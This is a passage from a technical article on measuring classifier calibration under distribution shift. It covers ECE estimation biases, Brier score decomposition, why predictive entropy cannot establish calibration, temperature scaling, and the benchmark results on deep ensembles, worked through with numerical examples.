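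Pooling several shifts is a last source of error. At each confidence level, the pooled gap is a weighted average of the gaps under the separate shifts, so the pooled ECE cannot exceed the weighted average of the separate ECEs. It is smaller whenever the model is overconfident under one shift and underconfident under another at the same level. Even when the gaps don't cancel, pooling hides which shift produced the miscalibration. Combining the 2,000 predictions in the table gives an ECE of 0.0725, which describes neither half. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary, since a benchmark with equal numbers of foggy and noisy pictures does not reflect how often a particular car will encounter fog. Ovadia and colleagues avoid pooling by computing ECE separately for each of 16 types of image corruption at five intensities, then showing the median, quartiles and extremes across types at each intensity.

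### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give every bin the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced bias for all the binned estimators they tried. It also made rankings of correction methods more consistent when Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. However, the edges of equal-count bins depend on the data. The top bin might cover 0.99 to 1 on source data and 0.93 to 1 on shifted data, so the two diagrams no longer compare the same confidence levels. Bins also become wide where predictions are sparse, which lets more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a bin.

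Another approach is to estimate the chance deviations and subtract them. Kumar and colleagues analyse a correction from meteorology that applies to squared gaps. The debiased estimate is

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(c_m - a_m)^2 - \frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

The subtracted term estimates the squared gap expected from chance alone. For the 1,000 shifted predictions, it lowers the estimate only from 0.0245 to 0.0238. With 100 predictions in the same proportions, the estimate would fall to about 0.0175. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), which studies medical predictions, arrives at the same correction for class-wise calibration. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative, as it is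 for the source data in the table, and it still misses cancellation within bins. For the absolute gaps in ECE, Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic correction without guarantees.

Smoothed estimators replace bins with a kernel, a weighting curve that counts each prediction most at its own confidence and less at levels further away. This removes the jumps at bin edges but requires choosing the curve's width. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths the logits with random noise of width $\sigma$ and proves that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\sigma}$, so a smaller $\sigma$ requires more data for the same accuracy. SmoothECE chooses the width automatically by setting it equal to the resulting error, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains. A badly chosen width can make a kernel estimator worse than binning. Roelofs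 and colleagues tested an earlier kernel estimator whose width rule had worked on its original synthetic example, and found that it had much more bias than any binned method on realistic confidences.

Some estimators set the bins from the data by assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which orders the predictions by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the more confident group is less accurate. This method needs no arbitrary settings, and for the Niamey forecasts it replaced the three conflicting diagrams with one. Roelofs and colleagues use the same assumption to choose the number of equal-sized bins, and their estimator had the least bias on realistic models.

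They justify the assumption by how networks learn from their training distribution, and they treat any shift between data splits as negligible. An evaluator cannot take the assumption for granted on shifted data. If some corruption made a classifier right on 55% of the answers it gave with 0.95 confidence and 65% of those it gave with 0.75 confidence, the algorithm would merge the two groups. The diagram would still show overconfidence, but not that the more confident answers were less accurate.

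Reporting the gaps with their signs takes no extra work and shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The signed average can supplement ECE but not replace it, because gaps of opposite sign cancel out. In the shifted example, both measures are 0.145, so no two bins have gaps of opposite sign.

Confidence intervals show which gaps could be due to chance. For predictions made with 0.95 confidence, 300 correct answers out of 400 give a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 79% for the accuracy, so the classifier is clearly overconfident there. For predictions made with 0.55 confidence, 125 out of 250 give 44% to 56%, which includes 55%, so those predictions may well be calibrated. The bootstrap is another option, which draws many new samples from the original and recomputes the measure each time. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw intervals as bands around either the observed curve or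 the diagonal. Bands around the diagonal show how far a calibrated model's curve would deviate from it by chance. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) constructs an interval for the squared-gap measure.

Confidence intervals for calibration error normally assume independent cases. Ten scans of one patient carry less information than scans of ten patients, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Resampling measures an estimate's variability but not its bias, so Roelofs and colleagues had to simulate models whose true calibration error they knew.

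No remedy removes every problem, so it helps to check that a conclusion holds under other measures. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeats its analysis of shifted images with other versions of ECE and with two proper scoring rules.

### The Brier score

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is the most familiar one. For yes-or-no questions it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome $h_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three terms:

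$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - h_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(c_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(a_m - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy. Despite its name, the reliability term is a penalty for miscalibration. Resolution rewards a model for separating groups with different accuracies, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. The running example gives:

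| | Source | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0245 |
| Resolution | 0.0176 | 0.0103 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1131 | 0.2318 |
| Brier score | 0.0955 | 0.2460 |

The Brier score gets much worse under shift, but about four fifths of the increase comes from the uncertainty term, which rises because the classifier makes more mistakes. A rising Brier score alone is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. Under shift, the penalty for miscalibration also exceeds the reward for resolution, so giving every answer the same confidence of 63.5% would score better than using the classifier's confidences as they stand.

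When confidences vary continuously, the split is no longer exact. Dimitriadis and colleagues solve this by recalibrating the forecasts with their merging algorithm and counting the difference between the original and recalibrated scores as miscalibration.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score for a finite list of outcomes splits in the same way. He points out that one forecaster's poor reliability can be outweighed by another's poor resolution. This is why a proper score and ECE can rank models differently, as with these two invented models of equal accuracy:

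| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 predictions | 0.75 confident, 75% correct | 0.85 confident, 95% correct |
| Other 500 predictions | 0.65 confident, 65% correct | 0.55 confident, 45% correct |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.2075 | 0.1575 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated but barely separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Model D's confidence is off by ten points at both levels but separates them much better. Model C therefore has the better ECE, while Model D has the better Brier score. Neither ranking is wrong, but only ECE (or the Brier score's reliability term) measures whether the stated confidences are right. However, ECE alone is a poor guide for choosing a model, because even the base-rate forecaster gets a perfect ECE.

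The other common proper score is the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Ovadia and colleagues note that it can overemphasize very small probabilities. An example whose correct label was given a probability of 0.001 adds as much to the total as about 135 correct answers given with 95% confidence. Brier scores from different papers may also be on different scales. With more than two classes, some researchers sum the squared errors over the classes, while Ovadia and colleagues average them, which makes the score ten times smaller on a ten-class task.

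### Accuracy above a threshold

Another common plot shows the accuracy of all predictions whose confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$, as $\tau$ increases. It matches the hospital's rule of accepting only confident diagnoses. For the shifted data in the example:

| Threshold | Predictions accepted | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| 0.7 | 750 | 68.0% | 85.7% |
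| 0.9 | 400 | 75.0% | 95.0% |

The curve rises steadily, which shows that more confident answers are more often correct, a property called discrimination. If the classifier replaced its three confidence levels with 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, in the same order, the accuracies at successive cut-offs would still be 63.5%, 68% and 75%, but its calibration would be far worse. A calibrated model also need not produce a rising curve, since one that gives every answer the same confidence has only a single level to plot.

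The height of the curve is more informative. Under perfect calibration, the accuracy above a threshold equals the mean confidence above it, so it can't be lower than the threshold. An accuracy of 75% above a threshold of 0.9 therefore indicates overconfidence, provided that the sample is large enough to rule out chance. A curve that stays above the threshold doesn't show that a model is calibrated, because a model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 60% confidence would also produce one, despite being badly underconfident. The number of predictions above the threshold matters too, because a model can achieve high accuracy there by accepting very few predictions. Ovadia and colleagues plot this number separately.

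### When labellers disagree

All these measures compare a model's answer with a correct label, but people sometimes disagree about the label. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say that one sentence follows from another, and 40 say that it does not. A model that gives "follows" a probability of 60% matches their opinions. But if the evaluator treats the majority answer as correct, the model is right on every such item and looks underconfident by 40 points. A model that ignored the disagreement and always reported 100% would look perfectly calibrated. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues that measuring calibration against the majority answer is theoretically problematic for such tasks. It proposes comparing the model's probabilities with the human judgements on each item, including their frequencies, ranking and entropy.

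In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, a preprint from July 2026, Dogah measured how much the choice of label matters when developers correct a model's probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. A number above one makes the probabilities more even. Dogah used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgements for each of a set of ambiguous sentence pairs. For each model, he fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the human label distributions, then used the Brier score to compare both sets of corrected probabilities with the human distributions.

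The temperature fitted to human distributions did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The difference was 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs. The sentence models also needed much more softening, with temperatures about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as those fitted to single labels.

The direction of this result is not surprising, because Dogah fitted the second temperature by minimizing the Brier score on half of the human-labelled test items and then used the same score on the other half. He fitted the first temperature to separate validation data with a different loss, the negative log-likelihood, so the difference in results reflects the data and the loss as well as the labels. The second temperature also reduced ECE, a measure based on single labels, in five of the six sentence-pair results, in one case from 0.241 to 0.041. This suggests that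 part of the benefit came from fitting to the ambiguous items themselves. A fairer comparison would fit both temperatures to the same items with the same loss and change only the labels.

In the remaining case, a small language model called DistilBERT, the temperature fitted to human distributions improved the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140 but worsened ECE from 0.091 to 0.130. Whether it improved calibration therefore depends on how correctness is defined.

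For a medical scan, a later biopsy may establish which disease the patient had, and an evaluator can use that result even if the radiologists disagreed. Many judgements about language can't be checked this way, and the distribution of human answers may be the best available standard. For corrupted photographs, an evaluator can use either the label of the clean original, which identifies what was photographed, or new labels from people who see only the corrupted version, which show what they can still recognize. A model could be calibrated to one set of labels and not the other, so the evaluator has to choose before computing any score.

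## Why entropy can rise while calibration fails

Predictive entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, so an evaluator can measure it without choosing between sets of labels. Calibration compares those probabilities with the correct answers, so entropy alone cannot show that a model is calibrated.

### The same predictions with different answers

Take any $n$ inputs and keep the model's predictions for them fixed. The mean entropy and the accuracy are

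$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where $p_i$ is the predictive distribution for input $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct labels appear only in the accuracy. Changing them can raise the accuracy at any confidence level to 1 or lower it to 0, and the mean entropy stays exactly where it was. The same entropy is therefore compatible with a calibrated model, an overconfident one and an underconfident one.

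The classifier in the running example answered 1,000 shifted yes-or-no questions, 400 with a confidence of 0.95, 350 with 0.75 and 250 with 0.55. The next table keeps those predictions and varies the correct answers. The second row has the accuracies from the example, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| Accuracy at 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 | Overall accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean entropy | ECE |
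|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 75%, 55% | 78% | 78% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 75%, 60%, 50% | 63.5% | 78% | 0.45 | 0.145 |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 78% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 78% | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The same argument applies to mean confidence, a full histogram of the confidences, and the amount of disagreement within a deep ensemble, because these too are computed only from predictions.

A change in the relation between inputs and answers can change a model's accuracy without changing the entropy of its predictions. After a recession, for example, a credit model gives the same applicants the same predictions, but its accuracy may be quite different.

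Most shifts also change the inputs, and then entropy often rises as accuracy falls. Someone with labelled data from many earlier shifts could learn how entropy and accuracy move together, then use entropy to estimate accuracy on a new shift. This may work well, but it assumes that the new shift resembles the earlier ones, and no one can confirm that from the new predictions.

### A rise of the wrong size

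Even when entropy moves in the right direction, it may not move far enough. In a yes-or-no task, a prediction with a confidence of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For 0.75 the entropy is 0.56, and for 0.55 it is 0.69. On the source data, where 70% of the predictions had a confidence of 0.95, the mean entropy was

$$0.7 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.56 + 0.1 \times 0.69 \approx 0.32$$

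On the shifted data, the mix changes to 40%, 35% and 25%, and mean entropy rises to 0.45. Ovadia and colleagues wanted entropy to rise under shift.

If the classifier had reported its actual accuracies under shift of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50 as its confidences, its mean entropy would have been 0.63. Calibration therefore required entropy to rise by 0.31, but it rose by only 0.13.

Higher entropy does not always improve calibration. Suppose the classifier keeps all its answers but reports a confidence of 0.5 for each. Its entropy is then the maximum for a yes-or-no task, but it is underconfident by 0.135, almost as large an error as before.

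| Confidences for the three groups | Mean entropy | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.145 |
| 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.635, 0.635, 0.635 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.135 |

The two middle rows are both perfectly calibrated, but their entropies differ because one separates the three groups and the other pools them. A given accuracy therefore has no single correct entropy for an evaluator to aim for.

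Entropy can help to test calibration once someone has the labels. If each answer $k$ occurs with its stated probability $p_k$, the expected negative log-likelihood is

$$\sum_{k} p_k \,(-\log p_k) = H(p)$$

A model whose whole predictive distribution is calibrated therefore has a mean negative log-likelihood equal to its mean entropy. On the source data, both are 0.32. On the shifted data, the negative log-likelihood is 0.74 but the entropy is only 0.45, so the classifier gave the correct answers much lower probability, on average, than its entropy implied. A difference this large rules out calibration, though equality would not prove it, since errors at different confidence levels can cancel.

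### When entropy and confidence rise together

Higher entropy always means lower confidence for a yes-or-no prediction, but not for one with three or more possible answers. If a prediction changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), its entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.95 while its confidence rises from 50% to 60%. The model has moved probability towards its top answer, but it has also spread the remainder over two answers instead of one, which has a larger effect on entropy.

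The effect grows with the number of answers. With $K$ answers and a confidence $c$ of at least one half, entropy can lie anywhere between

$$h(c) \quad \text{and} \quad h(c) + (1-c)\log(K-1)$$

where $h(c)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with confidence $c$. The lower limit applies when one other answer has all the remaining probability, and the upper limit when all the others share it equally. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 answers, a prediction made with 90% confidence can have an entropy between 0.33 and 1.02, and one made with 70% confidence between 0.61 and 2.68. The more confident prediction may thus have the higher entropy.

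Under distribution shift, a model's entropy can rise while its calibration gets worse. Suppose a model gives each of 100 photographs the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and classifies 50 correctly. After the shift, it gives each one (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and classifies 40 correctly. Entropy has risen as accuracy fell, but the model was calibrated before the shift and is now overconfident by 20 points, because its highest probability is 60% and its accuracy is 40%.

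Even in a yes-or-no task, mean entropy can rise without mean confidence falling. One prediction at 100% and one at 50% have a mean confidence of 75% and a mean entropy of 0.35 nats, while two predictions at 76% have a mean confidence of 76% and a mean entropy of 0.55 nats.

### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling can raise entropy on purpose. With every logit divided by the temperature $T$, the softmax probabilities become

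$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ keeps them in the same order, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change. For the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 84% to 63% and raises the entropy from 0.52 to 0.91. Every probability approaches $1/K$ as $T$ grows, and the top answer's probability approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero.

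Entropy rises with $T$ for every input, as its derivative shows:

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_p(z)}{T^3}$$

The numerator is the variance of the logits, weighted by the current probabilities, and is positive unless all the logits are equal. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ by minimizing the negative log-likelihood on labelled validation data. Without labels, there would be no reason to choose one temperature over another, because the entropy keeps rising as $T$ increases.

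In the running example, a single temperature happens to work very well. With $T = 2.7$, the confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 become 0.75, 0.60 and 0.52, which almost match the shifted accuracies of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50. But finding 2.7 requires labelled shifted data. The classifier was already calibrated on the source data, so the best temperature there is 1. A developer who tuned the temperature on source data would therefore leave the calibration error on the shifted data unchanged.

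A single temperature can't correct every pattern of errors, even when it is fitted with the right labels. The model in the earlier example is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.9 and 70% of the time at 0.6. If it answers equally many yes-or-no questions at each level, correcting the upper level requires $T = 1.58$, which softens the probabilities, while correcting the lower one requires $T = 0.48$, which sharpens them. Minimizing the negative log-likelihood gives a compromise of about 1.42, and the confidences become 0.82 and 0.57. The upper level is now nearly calibrated, but underconfidence at the lower level has grown from 10 points to 13. Mean entropy has risen and ECE has improved slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08, but users whose questions fall at the lower level get worse probabilities than before.

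### Why detection scores don't measure calibration

Many studies judge uncertainty by how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The usual score is AUROC, which in this setting is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one. AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies, so any change that preserves the order leaves AUROC the same, however much the change distorts the probabilities.

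Suppose a digit classifier has 99.9% confidence on every digit and 99.7% on every letter, with the remaining probability on one other digit. The entropies are about 0.008 and 0.020 nats, so a threshold between them detects every letter and AUROC is perfect. Yet the classifier's prediction for every letter is wrong, at 99.7% confidence. Conversely, a calibrated model that gives every input the same probabilities cannot distinguish shifted inputs from others.

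Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, divided ImageNet's classes by visual similarity, trained networks on 266 of them and used another 266 as unknown classes. They measured calibration error (ECE) only on the known classes and used detection scores for the unknown ones. Entropy was a better detector than the other uncertainty measures they compared, and it gave an AUROC of 0.87 for an ordinary ResNet-50. But with a threshold meant to accept 95% of known images, the network rejected only 38% of unknown ones. A fairly high AUROC can therefore leave most unfamiliar inputs undetected at the threshold a user needs.

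When they applied temperature scaling to this network, ECE on the known classes fell from 0.050 to 0.046 and AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.864. They describe the effect on detection as neutral and marginal. AUROC can change slightly because, with three or more answers, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher entropy or confidence. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is more confident than (0.58, 0.42, 0) before scaling, but at $T = 2$ the first has a confidence of 46% and the second 54%.

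The benchmark in Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, shows how far apart detection and calibration can be. It covers nine methods, all trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One test asks each method to detect photographs from CIFAR-10, which has other classes, and another measures ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs. These are four of the results, where the detection score is the area under a precision-recall curve, another measure based on ranking:

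| Method | Detection score | ECE on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.745 | 0.239 |
| DDU | 0.797 | 0.240 |
| Rank-1 BNN | 0.797 | 0.117 |
| Density-Softmax | 0.804 | 0.089 |

DDU adds a model of how typical an input's features are. It detects unfamiliar photographs better than the ordinary network and exactly as well as Rank-1 BNN, an approximate Bayesian network, but it is no better calibrated than the ordinary network. Detection and calibration can improve together, and in this benchmark the two best detectors were also the two best-calibrated methods on corrupted images. Still, a reader could not distinguish DDU from Rank-1 BNN by their detection scores alone.

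### Entropy tests with unknown classes

For their entropy tests, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits from MNIST and tested them on letters from NotMNIST. They compared deep ensembles of various sizes with MC-dropout, which runs one network many times with randomly disabled units and averages the predictions.

Both methods had low entropy on digits. On letters, adding networks to a deep ensemble raised its entropy much faster than adding runs raised the entropy of MC-dropout. MC-dropout still had a cluster of predictions with entropy near zero, so it assigned nearly all the probability to one digit for some letters. The members of the ensembles agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks trained on SVHN house-number digits and tested on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

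Part of the increase comes from averaging, because the entropy of an averaged distribution is never lower than the average entropy of its members. If one network predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another predicts (0.1, 0.9), each has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. Disagreement between networks is a sensible warning sign on unfamiliar inputs, but averaging adds the same amount of entropy whether the members' answers are right or wrong, so the increase could be too small, too large or about right.

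A further experiment came closer to testing calibration. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixed digits with letters, counted every prediction on a letter as an error, and plotted accuracy for the predictions above each confidence threshold. MC-dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, while deep ensembles did much better. Because this plot takes into account whether predictions are correct, it can reveal overconfidence that a histogram of entropies cannot.

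### Certainty far from the training data

Entropy does not always rise on unfamiliar inputs, and for one common type of network there is a mathematical reason. A ReLU network passes positive values through its hidden units unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its logits are a linear function of the input:

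$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà analyze what happens as one feature of an input grows without limit. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. If the rates differ, the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds all the others by an ever larger margin, and softmax turns that margin into a probability approaching 1. Hein and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2019 for inputs whose features are all scaled together.

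An invented example shows the effect. Starting from logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, suppose that each unit of some feature adds 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Increase in the feature | Logits | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 84% (cat) | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4, 4, 2 | 47% (cat and dog tied) | 0.89 |
| 50 | 8, 16, 10 | 99.7% (dog) | 0.02 |

Entropy rises as the input crosses the boundary between cat and dog, then falls almost to zero. An evaluator who tested only the moderate shift would conclude that the classifier becomes less certain on unfamiliar data.

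The theorem requires that no entry of the matrix $V$ be zero in the final region and that the logits' rates of change for the growing feature all differ. It describes the limit as that feature grows without bound, so it applies less to photographs, where a pixel has a maximum brightness, than to medical records, where a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit might be a thousand times too large. Ulmer and Cinà prove a related result for ensembles and for entropy, in which uncertainty converges to a fixed level that need not be low. If three of five networks become certain of "dog" and two of "fox", the averaged probabilities settle at 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67. The ensemble would still look uncertain, but its entropy would no longer change with distance from the training data.

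Some designs force entropy to rise far from the training data. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz tried a network that replaces each logit $z$ with $e^{-z^2}$, so that very large logits lead to equal probabilities, but could not make it perform competitively on ImageNet. Bui and Liu's method multiplies the logits by an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how common similar features were in the training data. This in effect gives each input its own temperature. An estimate of 0.5 is equivalent to a temperature of 2, and the prediction becomes uniform as the estimate approaches zero.

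In their benchmark this worked better than the alternatives, although an ECE of 0.089 on corrupted photographs is still a large error. Bui and Liu also state that their method cannot increase ECE if the original network's accuracy is at or below its confidence in every bin. This is too strong as a general claim, because a perfectly calibrated network meets the condition, and softening its probabilities would make it underconfident, raising its ECE. The method guarantees uniform predictions far from the training data, but these are calibrated only if the network's accuracy there has dropped to $1/K$.

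### Inputs with no correct answer on the list

Perfect calibration is impossible on unknown-class inputs, because every answer counts as an error and confidence is at least $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of known classes. A digit classifier shown only letters is therefore overconfident by at least 10 percentage points. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.1 percentage points, so a model that gave uniform predictions on all unknown inputs would be nearly calibrated. In practice, models rarely spread their probability so evenly.

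Deployed systems usually receive a mixture of known and unknown classes. Suppose that 30% of the inputs that receive a confidence of 0.9 belong to unknown classes, and that the model answers 90% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy at that level is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$$

The model was calibrated on the known classes but is overconfident by 27 points on the mixture. A developer who knew that 30% of the inputs were unknown could relabel 0.9 as 0.63, which would make the confidence correct. The other probabilities would still be wrong, because softmax would divide the remaining 0.37 among the other listed classes, although only 7% of these inputs belong to one of them. The relabelling would also fail if the mixture changed. For example, if the share of unknown inputs fell to 10%, accuracy on inputs originally given 0.9 confidence would be 0.81.

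The case for using entropy as the test here is that equal probabilities are the closest a softmax model's output can come to indicating that none of its answers applies. A user can set an entropy threshold and send inputs above it to a person, and an evaluator can measure entropy without knowing any true probabilities. However, ambiguous pictures of known classes also produce high entropy. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, give the example of a classifier of cows and camels, which should be unsure about both a blurry picture of either animal and a picture of a screwdriver. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) cannot be right for the screwdriver, although they would be exactly right for some blurry pictures.

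They instead add "none of these" to the list of possible answers. Systems usually reject unknown inputs by computing an unfamiliarity score, separate from the class probabilities, and comparing it with a threshold. This in effect gives "none of these" a probability of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Such probabilities are badly calibrated unless the detector never makes a mistake. For example, if the threshold rejects the most unusual 5% of familiar images, the system is completely certain and wrong about all of those images.

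Unified uncertainty calibration gives the extra answer a graded probability instead. It takes labelled images from the source distribution and relabels the 5% with the highest unfamiliarity scores as "none of these". It then fits a curve that converts the score into an additional logit, choosing the curve that best predicts the altered labels. Softmax divides the probability among all $K+1$ answers. The procedure needs no examples of unknown classes.

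Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested this on ImageNet networks with four unfamiliarity scores. The table gives ECE in percentage points for one of them, the negative of the largest logit:

| Test images | Hard threshold | Unified calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, known classes | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted known classes | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| NINCO, unknown classes similar to known ones | 40.3 | 37.0 |
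| iNaturalist, unknown classes | 22.6 | 17.3 |

The gains are largest on unknown classes and negligible on corrupted photographs, where rejecting an image counts as an error because its class is still one of the known ones. With a score based on the nearest training-like examples, unified calibration worsened ECE from 55.0 to 56.6 on ImageNet-C and from 54.5 to 57.4 on artistic renditions of known classes. Most calibration errors remain large under either method.

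Adding an extra answer makes calibration on unknown inputs possible, because the correct answer is now on the list, but it does not supply the right probability for that answer. The 5% of relabelled images are unusual pictures of known classes, and their number reflects the developer's choice of threshold. The true probability depends on how many unknown inputs the system will receive, just as the probability of disease given a shadow on an X-ray depends on how common the disease is. A developer cannot learn from labelled source data how many unknown inputs to expect.

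## What experiments find as inputs shift

Experimenters can alter labelled test cases and keep the labels, as in ImageNet-C, to measure calibration on shifted data without collecting new labels. They can then compare a classifier's confidence with its accuracy at any strength of the alteration.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues used this approach in what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They tuned every method on unshifted data and then tested it on increasingly shifted data. They compared a baseline of an ordinary network with temperature scaling, MC-dropout and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They also tested stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and versions of dropout and SVI that need less computation because they randomize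 only the last layer.

The first tests used handwritten digits from MNIST, rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts. All methods lost accuracy at a similar rate, but their Brier scores differed. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated predictions on normal digits, but under strong shift its Brier score was worse than that of nearly every method except the ordinary network. SVI was the least accurate method on normal digits and the best by a wide margin on heavily altered ones. It did not keep this advantage on larger problems because it was difficult to train.

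Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, making 80 altered versions of each. They also trained a network on 37 million online advertisements to predict whether a user would click. They replaced values of the 26 categorical features with random ones to imitate identifiers that appear and disappear over time, and made the shift stronger by replacing more values.

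The table gives the upper quartile of ECE for each method, the level that a quarter of the shifted test sets reached or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| MC-dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.292 | 0.123 | 0.136 |
| SVI | 0.187 | – | 0.254 |
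| Last-layer SVI | 0.275 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

Under strong corruption, the deep ensemble was clearly the best calibrated method on both image datasets, although its average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still large, at 11 points. Temperature scaling removed over a third of the ordinary network's calibration error on strongly corrupted CIFAR-10, but on the advertising data it did worse than no correction at all three quartiles. The ensemble also had a slightly higher ECE than a single network on the advertising data, despite a better Brier score, so its advantage in calibration did not extend to every kind of shift.

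Temperature scaling looks better when judged by entropy. When Ovadia and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 classifiers house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method. The method that ranks first by entropy on unknown classes can therefore differ from the one that ranks first by calibration on corrupted images. The result doesn't show high entropy and poor calibration on the same images, because the ECE figures come from corrupted photographs of known classes.

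The text experiment also used unknown classes. The network learned to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and was then tested on posts about ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on posts about the other topics, and temperature scaling barely raised entropy on them. In a similar test on bacterial DNA, with ten known classes and 60 unknown ones, the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

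### Why disagreement lowers confidence

The networks in a deep ensemble have the same design and train on the same data, but they start from different random weights. Averaging the predictions of $M$ such networks gives a confidence that satisfies

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p^{(m)}_k$$

where $p^{(m)}_k$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to answer $k$. The right-hand side is the average confidence of the separate networks. The two sides are equal only if some answer is a top choice of every network, so any disagreement about the top answer lowers the ensemble's confidence.

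Suppose five networks answer a yes-or-no question, each with 90% confidence:

| Votes for the two answers | Ensemble's confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 90% |
| 4 and 1 | 74% |
| 3 and 2 | 58% |

The ensemble has become less certain, even though none of its networks has. This is often the right response, because two different answers cannot both be correct. When the networks split three to two, at most 60% of them can be right on that question. Each is 90% confident, so their disagreement shows overconfidence without the need for labels.

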